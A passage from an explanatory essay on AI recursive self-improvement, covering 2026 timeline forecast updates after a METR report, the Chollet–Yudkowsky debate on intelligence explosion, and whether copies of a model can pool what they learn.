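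The disagreement is smaller for research done entirely on computers. An agent trying to make code faster can generate its own data by running the code and measuring the result. Missing data should matter more for designing chip factories or managing a company for decades. A rapid acceleration in software research followed by a much slower spread to other work would fit both Davidson's optimism about self-improvement and much of Reed's caution.

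### Who has changed their forecast

The clearest change in forecast after METR's report came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

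In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described a new way of estimating this date in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They take the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract 1, estimate how long the result takes to double, and continue the trend. For example, if engineers work 3 times as fast with AI, the result is 2. After two doublings it is 8, so engineers would work 9 times as fast. Their forecasts became only slightly earlier that month.

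The larger change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%.

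These forecasts use gains from AI that assists people to predict when AI will be able to replace them. That works if the remaining human tasks are similar to those AI already does. The two-paper experiment suggests that choosing a research direction may be different. If so, AI could make engineers much faster without removing the need for people. However, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress, would grow three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%.

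Dwarkesh Patel appears to have changed his mind too. In December 2025, he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly, since he already expected rapid acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

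Naam remains skeptical. Later in November, he cited newer data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that from June to October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models could do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or the benchmark trends implied. His evidence does not directly contradict METR's findings, because it comes from companies other than Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

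Eth and Davidson, Cunningham and colleagues, Lambert, and Thomas Kwa published their estimates before METR's report. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa used a simple model in February 2026 to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research by about 2032.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the role of the environment

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, an essay from November 2017. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems, and cited the no-free-lunch theorem in support. A human brain works well with a human body in a human society, but would be of little use in an octopus's body.

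Chollet also argued that people's circumstances limit what they achieve more than their brains do. Someone with Einstein's abilities who lived 10,000 years ago could not have discovered relativity. In his view, most human intelligence is outside the brain, in the language, books, tools and institutions that billions of people have built over thousands of years. He concluded that a single AI system could not bootstrap itself to superintelligence, just as a single person could not. He argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries provide better tools for further discoveries. Yet science has progressed at a roughly steady pace despite a huge increase in researchers and funding, because new discoveries become harder to make.

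Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", replied in December 2017. He pointed out that the no-free-lunch theorem has little force in a universe with regular laws, and that some brains work well across many more environments than others. People can work on the Moon, for example, although evolution never prepared them for it. He accepted that people need a suitable environment, but said their brains matter too, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't become a scientist.

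Yudkowsky has also long argued that science is a poor comparison for self-improving AI. Scientific discoveries have given people better instruments but have not redesigned their brains, whereas an AI system could improve the system that does the research. In October 2017, he cited AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, as evidence that AI doesn't always need accumulated culture. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human knowledge about Go within days by playing against itself.

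Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes a world where learning is impossible. The argument about culture is harder to settle. Language models start with a large share of what people have written down, so they don't have to rebuild civilization from nothing. But Chollet's point still applies to knowledge that nobody has recorded or discovered. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human experience because it had the same advantages as AlphaZero, and most research lacks those advantages.

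*AI self-improvement is possible*, a 2023 forum post, responds to the economist Robin Hanson's argument that if intelligence could improve itself without limit, some people or institutions would already have become ultraintelligent. Its answer is that human children may do something close to self-improvement. They develop more slowly than other animals but end up far more capable, and the post supposes that this is because their early mental systems build better ones. It estimates that a fully parallel AI system could go through the same process in five minutes to a day.

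A long childhood is weak evidence for this, because children also spend those years learning language and skills from other people, as Chollet's view would predict. The estimate of a day or less accounts for how much faster electronic signals are than nerve signals, but not for time spent waiting for experience of the world.

### Can copies share what one of them learns?

AI has an advantage over children and scientists because what it learns can be copied. Every new surgeon must train for years, but a company can copy a model's weights or an agent's notes to thousands of instances almost immediately. In his 2025 essay on continual learning, Patel argued that if AI systems could learn on the job, copies working in every occupation could pool their lessons. One model might then become superintelligent without further progress in algorithms.

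There is some evidence that shared lessons help. Mistral Large solved more customer-service tasks with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5 than with its own. Running many copies can also make a rare first success much more likely. If an attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working, one instance would need a million attempts on average, while a million instances trying once each have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A verifier can identify the success, and every copy can then use it. This works for computer programs and proofs, because each attempt takes little compute and many instances can try at the same time.

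But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Salvaggio points out that instances of a model share the same training, while recursive improvement needs varied input. Suppose n copies each estimate how well an experiment will work, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is then as accurate as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 copies are worth about 10 independent researchers, and adding more copies can never raise this above 10. Giving the copies different data, notes or instructions could lower the correlation, but simply running more of them could not.

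Combining what different copies learn is also harder than copying a single lesson. Two copies trained on different jobs end up with different weights, and overwriting one set with the other erases what that copy learned. A company could instead train one model on the records of both, but it would have to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Notes are easier to combine, though an agent with too many may do worse or fail to find the one it needs. Wrong lessons also spread as easily as right ones, so the faulty guideline that made one IBM agent stop after the first page of a list would do the same to any other agent given it.

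Copying an AI system doesn't remove the wait for real-world results. A thousand copies could plan a thousand medical trials at once, but each trial would take as long as ever, and no trial could use the others' results until they finished. A useful test would compare one agent that does 1,000 tasks in a row with 1,000 agents that each do one task and then pool their notes. If the pooled notes helped with new tasks as much as the single agent's experience did, copying would substitute for long experience. If they helped much less, some lessons must build on earlier ones, and adding copies would not make up for the time this takes.
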